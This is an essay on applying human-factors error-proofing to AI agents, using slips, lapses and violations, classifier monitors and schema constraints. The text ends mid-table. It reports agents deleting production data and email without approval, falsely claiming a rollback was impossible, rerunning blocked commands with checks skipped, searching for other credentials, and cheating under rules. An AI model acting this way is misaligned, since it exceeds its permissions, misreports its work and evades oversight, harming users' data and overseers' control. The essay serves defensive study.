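# Error-proofing techniques from human factors engineering applied to autonomous AI agents

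## Types of human error and the parts of an AI agent

Human factors engineering fits equipment, procedures and workplaces to what people can reliably do. One branch, error-proofing, changes the equipment or procedure so that a wrong action becomes impossible, or at least harder to take and easier to undo. For example, a driver has to press the foot brake before a car's gear lever will leave "park". *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a University of New Mexico course on medical error, links this feature to the Audi accidents of the 1980s, when cars lurched forwards or backwards as drivers shifted gear.

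Aviation, medicine and the process industries use many error-proofing features, and people who build AI agents now face a comparable problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on files, accounts or other systems. A wrong command can empty a database table whether it comes from an agent or a tired administrator. Whether remedies designed for human error also work for agents depends partly on the kind of error, because a device that catches one kind can be useless against another.

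### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual classification of human error comes from James Reason, the British psychologist who wrote *Human Error* (1990). His definition, reproduced in the University of New Mexico course, is that an error is any planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. *To Err is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine's report on patient safety in American health care, stresses that this definition depends on intention. An error occurs either when an action departs from the intention or when it follows an intention that was wrong.

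A **slip** is a correct intention carried out wrongly. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents. In one, a person meant to toss a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet, in a different room. Pilots make the same kind of slip. In the early 1940s, the human factors pioneer Alphonse Chapanis found that tired pilots who had just landed sometimes retracted the undercarriage instead of the flaps, according to the magazine *The Psychologist*.

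Norman also proposed that an intention activates a set of learned routines, which he called schemas, and that each routine fires when the circumstances match its trigger conditions well enough. Because the match need not be exact, a routine can fire in the wrong situation. Errors can occur while the person forms the intention, while the routines activate, or when they fire. Norman's "mode errors" occur while the person forms the intention. The person misreads the state of the system and does what would have been right in another state. Most of the mode errors in his collection came from computer use. In one experimental text editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" into a manuscript while the program was in command mode destroyed both the manuscript and the normal means of undoing the damage.

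A **lapse** occurs when a person forgets or loses track of a step or rule they knew. For example, someone goes out to post a letter and comes home to find it on the hall table. *Understanding Rules Noncompliance*, a National Academies report, cites a 2006 study by DiFiore and Cardosi in which pilots reported that controllers forgot an aircraft was holding on the runway and cleared another to land there. Norman classed such failures as slips, while Reason gave them a separate name. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his later book *The Human Contribution*, Reason argued that omissions are the most frequent type of error. A person can omit a step while making the plan, holding it in memory or carrying it out, and the final check can then miss the omission.

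A **mistake** is an action carried out as planned when the plan itself is wrong. A baker who follows a misprinted recipe can measure the salt exactly and still spoil the bread. In Reason's hospital examples, a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems, and a junior doctor makes no adjustment because they never learned that kidney disease requires one. Both doctors do what they planned to do, so they probably wouldn't find the error by rechecking their own prescriptions.

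A **violation** is a deliberate departure from a rule the actor knows. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another chapter of the same book, Reason gave the example of the muddy tracks that people wear across the grass of a city park because the architect's paths take longer. *Normalisation of deviance* (2018), an article in New Zealand's aviation safety magazine *Vector*, describes a passenger who arrived late for a charter flight to an important meeting. The crew made up the time by skipping most of the pre-flight and take-off checks. The passenger wrote to praise them, and the chief executive, who didn't know about the skipped checks, passed on the compliment. The crew meant to skip the checks but did not intend a crash, which fits Reason's description of violations as usually deliberate but not malevolent. There are several kinds of violation, and what it means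 for an AI agent to "know" a rule is a separate question.

Classifying errors matters because different types need different remedies, as Reason (1995) argued for health care in *Understanding adverse events*. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen to people who know the job so well that they have stopped concentrating on it, but better design can reduce them. It considers training based on good procedures the main defence against mistakes. For violations, it recommends designing them out, detecting more of them, keeping rules practical and explaining the reasons for those rules. It also warns that an incident may fit more than one category. Reason interpreted the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as involving mistakes by the people who planned the experiment, a serious operator slip that took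 the reactor below its required power, and a series of deliberate departures from procedure.

### Correcting the person or changing the system

Two investigators can agree that a nurse made a slip but recommend different remedies, depending on whether they take the person approach or the system approach described in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). The person approach attributes unsafe acts to an individual's forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and tries to correct the individual through posters, additional written procedures, retraining or discipline. The system approach assumes that people err even in the best organisations, so it changes their working conditions and adds defences that stop errors or limit their damage.

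Reason granted that the person approach is appealing because people seem free to choose between safe and unsafe conduct. Some unsafe acts are egregious, but most are not, and he cited an analysis of aviation maintenance that found some 90% of quality lapses blameless. Errors also recur in patterns that have little to do with who is on duty. A British railway study of trains that had passed signals at danger found that a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases. This pointed more to badly placed or inconspicuous signals, which replacement drivers would also miss, than to error-prone drivers.

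The Institute of Medicine analysed a case in which a nurse new to the team set up three infusion pumps for heart surgery, one of them a slightly different model from those she knew. The anaesthesiologist usually checked the pumps, but he was running late and only glanced at them. During the operation, medication flowed freely from one pump into the patient, who received an overdose and recovered. Retraining the nurse, the typical response, would not have changed the pump's design, the surgical schedule or the handover between colleagues. Neither she nor the anaesthesiologist knew whether a pump could have a built-in mechanism against free flow. Hospitals can now buy tubing that shuts itself off when someone removes it from the pump. It might not have prevented this overdose, since the hospital had discarded the tubing and never established the cause, but it does prevent free flow on removal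 without relying on staff to close the tubing.

High-technology systems usually have several such defences, which Reason compared to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm normally follows only when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes come from the actions of front-line workers. Others come from what he called latent conditions, such as an unworkable procedure or an alarm that nobody trusts. These conditions result from decisions by designers and managers, and can lie dormant for years.

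### Ranking controls by how little they rely on attention

If changing conditions works better than urging people to be careful, some changes should also work better than others, and safety bodies have published rankings of them. The best known in medication safety is the hierarchy of effectiveness from the US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP). ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP's Hierarchy of Effectiveness* gives ISMP's 2026 account of the hierarchy, with examples for every level.

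| Leverage | Control | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Forcing functions | Feeding syringes that will not connect to intravenous lines |
| High | Barriers and fail-safes | Tubing that stops the flow when it leaves the pump |
| High | Automation and computerization | Barcode scanning when staff give a drug |
| Medium | Standardization and protocols | Patient weights in metric units only |
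| Medium | Redundancies | An independent double-check before a high-alert drug |
| Medium | Warnings, alerts, reminders and checklists | A checklist for reviewing chemotherapy orders |
| Low | Rules and policies | A policy on which patient identifiers to confirm, and when |
| Low | Educational programs | Medication safety orientation for new staff |
| Low | Available information | Dosing charts on emergency carts |
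| Low | Suggestions to "be more careful" | A reminder not to rush and to read the label |

Forcing functions rank highest. A forcing function is a design feature that blocks an action until a condition is met, like the car's brake-and-lever arrangement. It works even when the person using it is having a bad day. The whole ranking follows this logic, with the strongest strategies changing the system in which people operate and those further down relying more on vigilance and memory (Pharmacy Times, 2007). Rules rank low because staff often break them. Education also ranks low because people may not absorb it or apply it at the right moment, and they forget what they don't use.

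The National Center for Patient Safety (NCPS), part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, ranks interventions on the same principle and calls its top group "not reliant on individual memory/vigilance". Both lists put interlocks and other forcing functions at the top and checklists in the middle, but NCPS counts standard equipment and processes among the stronger actions, while ISMP places them one level down. Such differences are to be expected, because the order is based on reasoning about human performance and ISMP attaches no error rates to its levels.

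The ISMP table classes a double-check by a second person as a redundancy, of medium strength, but lists a *rule* requiring a double-check among the weak controls. The strength of a check therefore depends largely on what makes it happen. An instruction telling an agent to "ask before deleting" is a rule. The control is stronger only if the deletion cannot run until somebody has answered.

Strong controls take longer to build. Wan and Bolton also argue, in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, that the more actions a constraint rules out, the less the operator can improvise in situations the designer did not foresee. They therefore advise engineers to pick the least restrictive constraint that still prevents the error. Reason's work on unusually safe organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, supports this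 concern, since timely adjustments by people are among the most important safeguards there. ISMP recommends combining strong and weak controls, and warns that too many alerts and checklists become a burden.

### How an agent acts, and where to intervene

An agent has two main parts. One is the language model, which takes in text and produces text. The other is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it information, receives its requests and decides whether to run them. They work in a loop:

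1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read at this step: its standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call, a structured request to run one operation, such as a shell command or a file edit. It often writes out some reasoning first.
3. The harness runs the call or refuses it.
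4. The result, whether data, a confirmation or an error message, goes into the context, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model returns an answer with no further call.

The model never touches the database directly. Every effect it has on the world passes through step 3, so engineers have a fixed place to put a check. The context can contribute to lapses because it has limited room. On a long task, the harness may have to cut or summarise earlier text, and a rule from the first page can disappear.

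Engineers can train the model further to change how it tends to act, change its instructions, or add an environment control, which is a safeguard in the harness, the tools or the target system. Training resembles education in the hospital ranking and instructions resemble rules, both of which are in the bottom group, while many environment controls resemble forcing functions and barriers. But ISMP ranked its controls by how much they depend on human memory and vigilance. A language model has neither in the human sense, so the ranking needs separate evidence for agents.

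### An agent deletes test records

Suppose that a company keeps its customers' orders in a live database. Its testers place dummy orders in the same table, and a column named `is_test` marks them. In October an employee asks an agent to delete last month's test records. The agent's instructions contain two rules: back up the rows before any deletion, and delete nothing from the live database without approval from its owner. Once the agent has met both, the right command is short:

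`DELETE FROM orders WHERE is_test = true AND created_at >= '2026-09-01' AND created_at < '2026-10-01';`

In a slip, the agent writes a correct plan but issues the wrong command. For example, an agent plans to delete September's test orders but leaves `is_test = true` out of the call, and the database also deletes every order customers placed that month. In what Norman calls a mode error, the agent means to test the command on a spare copy of the database but is still connected to the live one.

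A lapse would be forgetting the backup. The agent restates the backup rule at the start, spends forty tool calls finding its way around the tables, and then issues a correct command to delete the right rows, but without backing them up first.

The agent makes a mistake if it finds September rows with an empty `is_test` column and concludes that any order with a total of zero must be a test. Some customers paid with vouchers that covered the full price, so the command deletes their orders even though it does exactly what the agent planned.

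The agent commits a violation if it knowingly breaks the approval rule. For example, the owner has not replied, and the agent notes in its reasoning that approval is still missing but deletes the rows anyway to finish the task.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to compare the action with the plan behind it. The investigator can ask a person what they planned, but for an agent the nearest substitute is the text the model wrote before the tool call, which may not accurately reflect what produced the call.

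Five techniques from human factors engineering could each act somewhere in this task:

- **Constraints built into tools** leave the agent with no way to express the dangerous action.
- **Interlocks** permit an action only while the system is in a specified state.
- **Confirmation gates** hold an action until a person or an automated checker approves it.
- **Limited permissions** keep the agent's account away from data and operations that the task does not need.
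- **Checklists** give the agent a fixed list of steps or conditions to confirm at a set point in the task.

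## The argument that techniques made for people also suit AI agents

Engineers designed the five techniques for nurses, pilots and plant operators. The case for using them on agents as well has four premises:

1. Some harmful agent actions are unintended errors, like human slips and lapses.
2. The techniques act on the action and not on the mind behind it, so they need no human psychology.
3. Designers can name the dangerous actions in advance.
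4. The actor does not look for a way round the safeguard.

The argument depends on some of the four more than others. A lock on the live database would stop a deliberate deletion even if agents never made unintended errors. But if agents look for ways around the lock, it blocks only the routes its designer thought of.

### Unintended errors in agents

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, take the comparison with people most literally. They start from the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error, and give each one an equivalent in agents. Six of them show the approach:

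| Cause in people | Equivalent in an agent |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | A decision needs more context than the agent can process |
| Distraction | Other text in the context leads the agent to neglect a policy |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than the model can respond |
| Pressure | The agent puts speed ahead of accuracy |
| Lack of knowledge | Reference material is missing, or the model's own information is out of date |
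| Norms | Habits implicit in the model conflict with a policy |

The paper reports no experiments, and some of the equivalents are loose. For instance, "lack of resources" becomes a missing connection to the right software. Fatigue is the most useful entry because it leads to a testable prediction that an agent with too much text to process will drop instructions it followed earlier. The remedy differs, however, because a tired nurse needs sleep, while engineers can shorten or rebuild an agent's context at any moment.

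Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions by its coding agent. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it found. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In prompt injection, instructions planted in a file or web page divert the agent from the user's task. The fourth cause is a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

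In Anthropic's list, only the honest mistake is clearly an unintended error, and in Reason's terms it is usually a mistake rather than a slip or lapse. Overeagerness could be a mistake or a violation, depending on whether the agent had a rule against what it did. This matters because HSE recommends better design mainly for slips and lapses, and Anthropic's list has no separate category for either.

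*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, has the largest collection of cases. It sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 failure modes, and one incident can have several. The most common mode, found in 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which the agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

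The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user took part at each step, and 242 as high autonomy. All 12 failure modes appeared at both levels, but in different forms. A chatbot's error is typically a wrong answer that the user can reject, whereas a more autonomous agent may already have changed a file or spent money. Because the collection contains only failures, it cannot show whether closer supervision makes them rarer.

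The taxonomy also cannot show how many incidents were slips, lapses or violations, because the coders relied on what the source reports documented and avoided inferring intentions. Their counts cover only incidents that became public, so they do not measure how often each failure occurs in use. Evidence of lapses has to come from cases and experiments in which somebody knows what the agent's instructions were and when it lost them.

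### Rules that drop out of the context

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an agent she ran on a computer in her home, had deleted her email in bulk. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a test inbox for weeks, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

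In posts reproduced by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier text with a summary written by a model. She said compaction had lost her instruction.

By that account the deletion was a lapse, but the diagnosis is Yue's own, and she had doubts about it. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one. A lost rule also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Sources disagree about the damage. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon put the loss at more than 200 emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete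 them.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on the same pattern. They gave an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an inbox to review and told it not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

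The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. The agent had the rule in its context in those 13 sessions, so losing the rule cannot fully explain the deletions. Other errors in the summaries may have contributed. In one session, the summary omitted the rule and also changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam email.

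*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a missing rule can cause the violation. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did some unrelated work and then received a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full context was available. After compaction, they broke rules in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

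GLM-5.1's perfect score depended on its summaries. The model broke the rule in 60% of episodes when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when he restored the rule to the same summary. In a separate comparison, it broke company-specific rules in 7% of episodes after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's. Compaction had much less effect on compliance with rules that models tend to follow anyway. It raised violations by 6 percentage points for general safety norms, such as protecting a customer's social security number, and by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit.

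Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for commercial products. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used longer and more realistic tasks. In one, agents had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. The average loss per summary varied widely between models. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51.

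The same researchers examined 44 coding sessions between real users and agents. Summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can recover much of what it was told to build by rereading the files it has already written, but an instruction not to touch something usually leaves no trace in those files.

In the software-rebuilding runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so forgetting the rules does not explain why the cheating began. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even contribute to the loss of the rules, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little incentive to restate the rule in its summary.

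An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its instructions. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran long software-debugging conversations under eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with rule-by-rule data showed the same pattern, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, rarely broke the rules.

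These models kept following the required steps but stopped following the prohibitions, which is almost the reverse of the usual human lapse of leaving out a required step. No one has tested whether a ban on deleting data weakens in the same way as a ban on bullet points.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that agents have lapses. They provide much less evidence about slips, because none of them tested whether agents sometimes plan correctly and then issue the wrong command.

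### The Replit deletion as a hard case

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. SaaStr reports that the agent kept making unauthorised code changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters, and that it ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

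Was this a lapse, a mistake or a violation? Each possibility would leave different evidence.

| Type of error | What the agent had at the time | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | The freeze was missing from the context or had lost its influence | The log shows no freeze in the context, or repeating it just before the command prevents the deletion |
| Mistake | The agent had a false picture of the database | Its earlier reasoning describes the data as empty or disposable, or a clear "production" label prevents the deletion |
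| Violation | The agent had both the rule and a correct picture | Its earlier reasoning acknowledges the freeze, and neither the reminder nor the label makes a difference |

The agent's confession is weaker evidence of a violation than it first appears. The agent stated that it had deleted the database without permission during an active freeze, and SFist (2025) reports that it admitted disregarding a directive to show all proposed changes first. But it produced these statements afterwards, in answer to an angry user. They show that the model could connect the deletion with the rule at that point, but not that the rule played any part when it issued the command. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also explained that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A person might explain the same accident that way, and a model trained on human writing can produce such a sentence whatever happened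 beforehand. The agent also made a false statement about the rollback, which is another reason to give its explanations little weight.

The deletion can reasonably be classed as a mistake. Lemkin's preview and production versions used the same database, which Lemkin himself had not realised. If the agent took the database for a development copy and then saw empty results, it could have concluded that there was no data to lose. If it knew the difference between development and production but lost track of which database it was connected to, the deletion would be closer to Norman's mode error.

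A complete lapse is harder to reconcile with eleven warnings, although Gamage's results show that a rule can lose its effect while it is still in the context. The repeated code changes look more like violations than the deletion does. A mistake fits the published facts about the deletion at least as well. The log of what the model read and wrote just before the command would be better evidence than anything it wrote later.

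Unlike investigators of human accidents, investigators of agent accidents can also rerun the moment before the deletion, if they have the log and the same version of the model. They can change one line of the context at a time, as Chen did with his summaries. They need many runs because a model can respond differently to identical text.

### Blocking an action whatever its cause

Replit could act without settling the question. Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. If an agent can reach only the development database, the same command destroys only development data, whether the agent forgot the freeze, misread the situation or ignored an order.

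Anthropic makes the same argument about its four causes, since the defence against each is to block the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks risky tool calls before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification cannot affect its decision.

That holds for constraints, interlocks and limited permissions, which work without the agent's cooperation. It is less true of a checklist, which the agent has to read and apply and could neglect like any other text in its context. A confirmation gate depends on the approver's attention rather than the agent's. Instructions are even less of a barrier. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon describe a prohibition typed into a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others".

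Even a check outside the agent sometimes needs information beyond the action itself. A command that deletes September's test orders is harmless only if a backup exists and the owner has approved. Software can look for a backup, but approval may be harder to establish. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, which did not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

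### Naming dangerous actions in advance

Many company rules are easy to check automatically. In Chen's experiment, ordinary software graded most of the behaviour by checking the agent's tool calls for a recipient outside the company, a purchase above $100 or a database command aimed at the wrong region. A harness could run much the same test before each call is carried out and block any call that fails. The rules that agents lost most often in compaction were therefore among the easiest to enforce outside the model.

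General-purpose tools make harmful actions harder to block. A filter that blocks the word `DELETE` on the orders table misses `TRUNCATE`, which empties the table, and `DROP`, which removes it. An agent could also overwrite the table with an old copy. A rule that prohibits the effect, losing live orders, covers all of these cases, but the check then has to work out which commands would cause that loss.

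Anthropic tries to do this by telling its classifier to judge an action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, for example, the classifier evaluates the contents of the script. Auto mode has more than twenty rules on what to block, and it suspends any standing permissions that are known to let an agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic concedes that any list of such permissions will be incomplete.

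Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that designers may assume a narrower set of behaviours than the real system can produce, a problem safety engineers know from other industries. A list of forbidden actions covers only the behaviours somebody thought of, and it is weakest when harm comes from several steps that each look harmless.

### When an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle

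When a car's gear lever will not move, the driver normally presses the brake, because the driver and the car's designer want the same thing. People do bypass safeguards, which Reason classes as violations, but error-proofing works best against errors that people would have avoided had they noticed them.

Agents do not always stop when an action is refused. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Bellay and colleagues suggest that an agent can also correctly reject a forbidden action but keep rephrasing it until one version no longer appears to break the policy. They do not measure how often this happens. An agent may also get past a control without looking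 for a way around it, as Amazon's Kiro agent did when it inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person sign-off.

Agents are useful partly because they persist. When a test fails, the user normally wants the agent to try something else. But the harness returns refusals through the same channel as other errors, so the agent may try to get around those too. Auto mode therefore tells the agent, with each refusal, to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and calls in the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

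### Other differences between agents and people

Agents are in some ways easier to protect than people. A harness can check every tool call, or only those that engineers select, whereas no hospital could have a pharmacist watch every nurse's every movement. Claude Code, for example, allows edits inside a project folder without consulting the classifier, because users can review them through version control.

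Engineers can also remind an agent of a rule as often as they like. Chen stored each rule outside the summary and restored it after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues, who ran the inbox experiment, used a separate program to extract users' constraints before compaction and append them to the summary. The program preserved over 90% of the constraints in three kinds of task, while ordinary compaction preserved an average of 17%.

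Other differences make agents more dangerous. For example, many copies of one model can make the same error. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon report that Lovable's agent, which builds web applications, wrote an access check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. If 170 developers had worked separately, it is extremely unlikely that they would all have made this mistake.

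Shared errors also weaken double-checking. If two independent reviewers each miss one dangerous command in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the reviewers are copies of one model and misread the same commands, the second catches nothing new and the miss rate stays at one in ten. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar fault in conventional risk analysis, where engineers multiply low failure probabilities for individual components and gain a false sense of control. One advantage of uniformity is that a correction to the model or harness can reach every copy at once.

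Finally, agents act quickly. An agent in the code editor Cursor was doing routine work for the company PocketOS when it used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also gave it control over production systems, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues classify this as one of 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it, 54 of them at high autonomy. A person watching the screen would have had little time to understand the command and cancel it, so protecting the data required a safeguard that was in place before the agent started.

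## Tools that make the wrong action impossible to express

Engineers can build a safeguard into an agent's tool before the agent starts. The tool accepts only certain requests, and the agent has no way to express any others. Factories and hospitals use physical versions of the same idea.

### Poka-yoke in the factory

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, made such devices, known in Japanese as poka-yoke (mistake-proofing), central to quality control. Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, define a poka-yoke device as any mechanism that either prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at a glance. Shingo argued that workers will always make errors, but that an error becomes a defect only if nobody catches and corrects it in time.

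In one of his examples, a worker assembling a part with two push buttons sometimes forgets to put a spring under one of them. The remedy is for the worker to count two springs into a small dish before starting, so that a spring left in the dish at the end reveals the omission. The dish does not stop anyone from forgetting a spring, and it works only if the worker looks at it.

General Motors had a machine that welded nuts to sheet-metal panels. The nuts fed in automatically, out of the operator's sight, and the machine would run even when no nut had arrived. Engineers put a wire through the electrode so that current flowed only if a nut was touching it. Without a nut, the machine now stays idle. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Poka Yoke* calls this a "shutdown" device and considers such devices more powerful than "warning" devices, such as a buzzer or a light.

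The welding machine is an interlock because it tests a condition before it runs. Other preventive devices rely on shape alone. Dan Lockton's *Eight design patterns for errorproofing* gives the example of a SIM card, whose bevelled corner keeps it from going in the wrong way round.

### Spinal connectors that do not fit intravenous syringes

Hospitals long used one type of fitting, the Luer connector, to join syringes, needles and tubing for several routes into the body, so a syringe filled for a vein would also fit a device leading to the spine. *Local anesthetic overdose during nurse-led epidural analgesia due to occlusion alarm misinterpretation* cites a review that found 130 reported misconnections of spinal, epidural and nerve-block equipment between 1999 and 2019. An intravenous drug went into the epidural space around the spinal membranes in 38 of them and into the spinal fluid in 33.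 In 36, an epidural drug went into a vein.

An international standard published in 2016 specified a dedicated connector, sold as NRFit, for spinal and epidural equipment. NHS England's alert *Transition to NRFit connectors for intrathecal and epidural procedures* (2024) explains that a Luer syringe cannot attach to a device with the new connector. The alert gave NHS-funded organisations until 31 January 2025 to complete the change.

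Reports written after hospitals adopted new connectors cover practical experience better than they cover injuries. GEDSA, a suppliers' association with an interest in the change, announced in *Japan health system improves patient safety with adoption of NRFit neuraxial connectors* (2021) that every hospital in Japan had switched. *NRFit connectors in regional anaesthesia*, a review based on two years of use at a hospital near Madrid, describes the connectors as preventing wrong-route errors.

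Other redesigned connectors had side effects. *Accidental epidural catheter removal rates and strength required for disconnection* cites reports that epidural catheters came out early after an earlier change of standard, because connectors became blocked or separated from their filters. Omi and Ohmura report that Japan could not complete its switch to a feeding-tube connector from the same family of standards because the connector's narrower bore caused too many practical problems. Japan has used two standards at once since May 2022.

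A fall in injuries would be hard to measure, because reported cases are so rare that one hospital could go years without any under either system. NHS England (2024) did not fully search its incident records before issuing the alert, on the grounds that the danger had been known since the 1980s. The case for the connector therefore rests mainly on the fact that the two parts cannot join, and less on a measured reduction in harm.

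### Closed lists, schemas and file paths

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang applied the Japanese term to agents in *Building effective agents*, an Anthropic guide for developers. Their advice to "Poka-yoke your tools" means changing a tool's arguments so that mistakes are harder to make.

Anthropic's "Building Effective Agents" describes a coding agent that made errors with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's main folder. A relative path such as `reports/june.csv` starts from the agent's current folder, so the same text can point to different files at different times. An absolute path such as `/home/ana/reports/june.csv` always points to the same place. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths and found that the model then used it "flawlessly". The article gives no counts, but the change removes an opportunity for what Norman called a mode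 error, because the agent no longer has to keep track of its current folder.

A second method is to restrict a field to a fixed list of values, called an enum. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents*, published in September 2025, shows a field for the length of a tool's reply that accepts only "concise" or "detailed". It also advises designers to give fields unambiguous names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

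A schema applies the same discipline to the whole tool call. It is a machine-readable description of which fields the call must contain, what type of value each one takes, and whether the agent may add others. For the company that wants to delete test orders, an engineer could replace free-form database commands with a tool called `delete_test_orders` and give it this schema:

```
{
  "type": "object",
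  "properties": {
    "database": { "enum": ["copy", "live"] },
    "month": { "type": "string",
               "pattern": "^2026-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])$" }
  },
  "required": ["database", "month"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The agent now supplies two values, and the tool writes the database command itself:

1. The agent names the database. There is no default, so it cannot stay connected to the live database by oversight and run the command there.
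2. The agent gives a month in 2026. The pattern rejects "last month", "September" and a blank.
3. The tool adds the condition `is_test = true`. The agent has no field in which to change it or leave it out.

The agent can no longer delete customers' orders through this tool by leaving out `is_test = true`. It could still do so by sending raw commands to the same database, so the engineer also has to revoke its permission to send them.

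### Checking a call afterwards or constraining it as the model writes

A schema can be enforced at two points, as *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) explains. The harness can let the model write any call, check it against the schema, and return an error if it doesn't match. Alternatively, the software that runs the model can prevent the model from writing an invalid call at all.

The second method, called constrained decoding, enforces the schema as the model writes each token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software removes those that would break the schema before picking one. If the schema allows only the fields `database` and `month`, the model cannot add a third field. Providers often offer this as a "strict" setting.

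Ronacher became interested in the difference because of a fault in Pi, a coding harness. Its edit tool takes pairs of old and new text. Claude Opus 4.8 often wrote both texts correctly but then added a field that did not exist, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, so Pi rejected the call. When Ronacher continued one user's long session, about 20% of the calls failed. A single fresh request did not reproduce the problem. Older Claude models did not have it, so a more capable model was worse at following this schema. Strict mode eliminated the failures in his runs.

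His hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models in a harness much like its own Claude Code, which silently drops unexpected fields and accepts several alternative names for the expected ones. If the training harness did the same, a malformed call would still complete the task and earn a reward. Shingo wanted workers to get feedback at the point of the error, and silent repair removes that feedback. Strict mode has a drawback too, since Anthropic limits how complex a tool's definition can be in that mode.

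### What schemas change in experiments

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tested the strict setting on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They gave it 100 programming problems and one tool, `run_tests`, which ran the model's code. On 23 problems, the model instead tried to call the function it was supposed to write, such as `check_password_strength`, as if that were a tool.

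They then tried several remedies on the same problems:

| Version of the interface | Calls to the wrong tool, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Short tool description | 23 |
| More detailed schema, not enforced | 22 |
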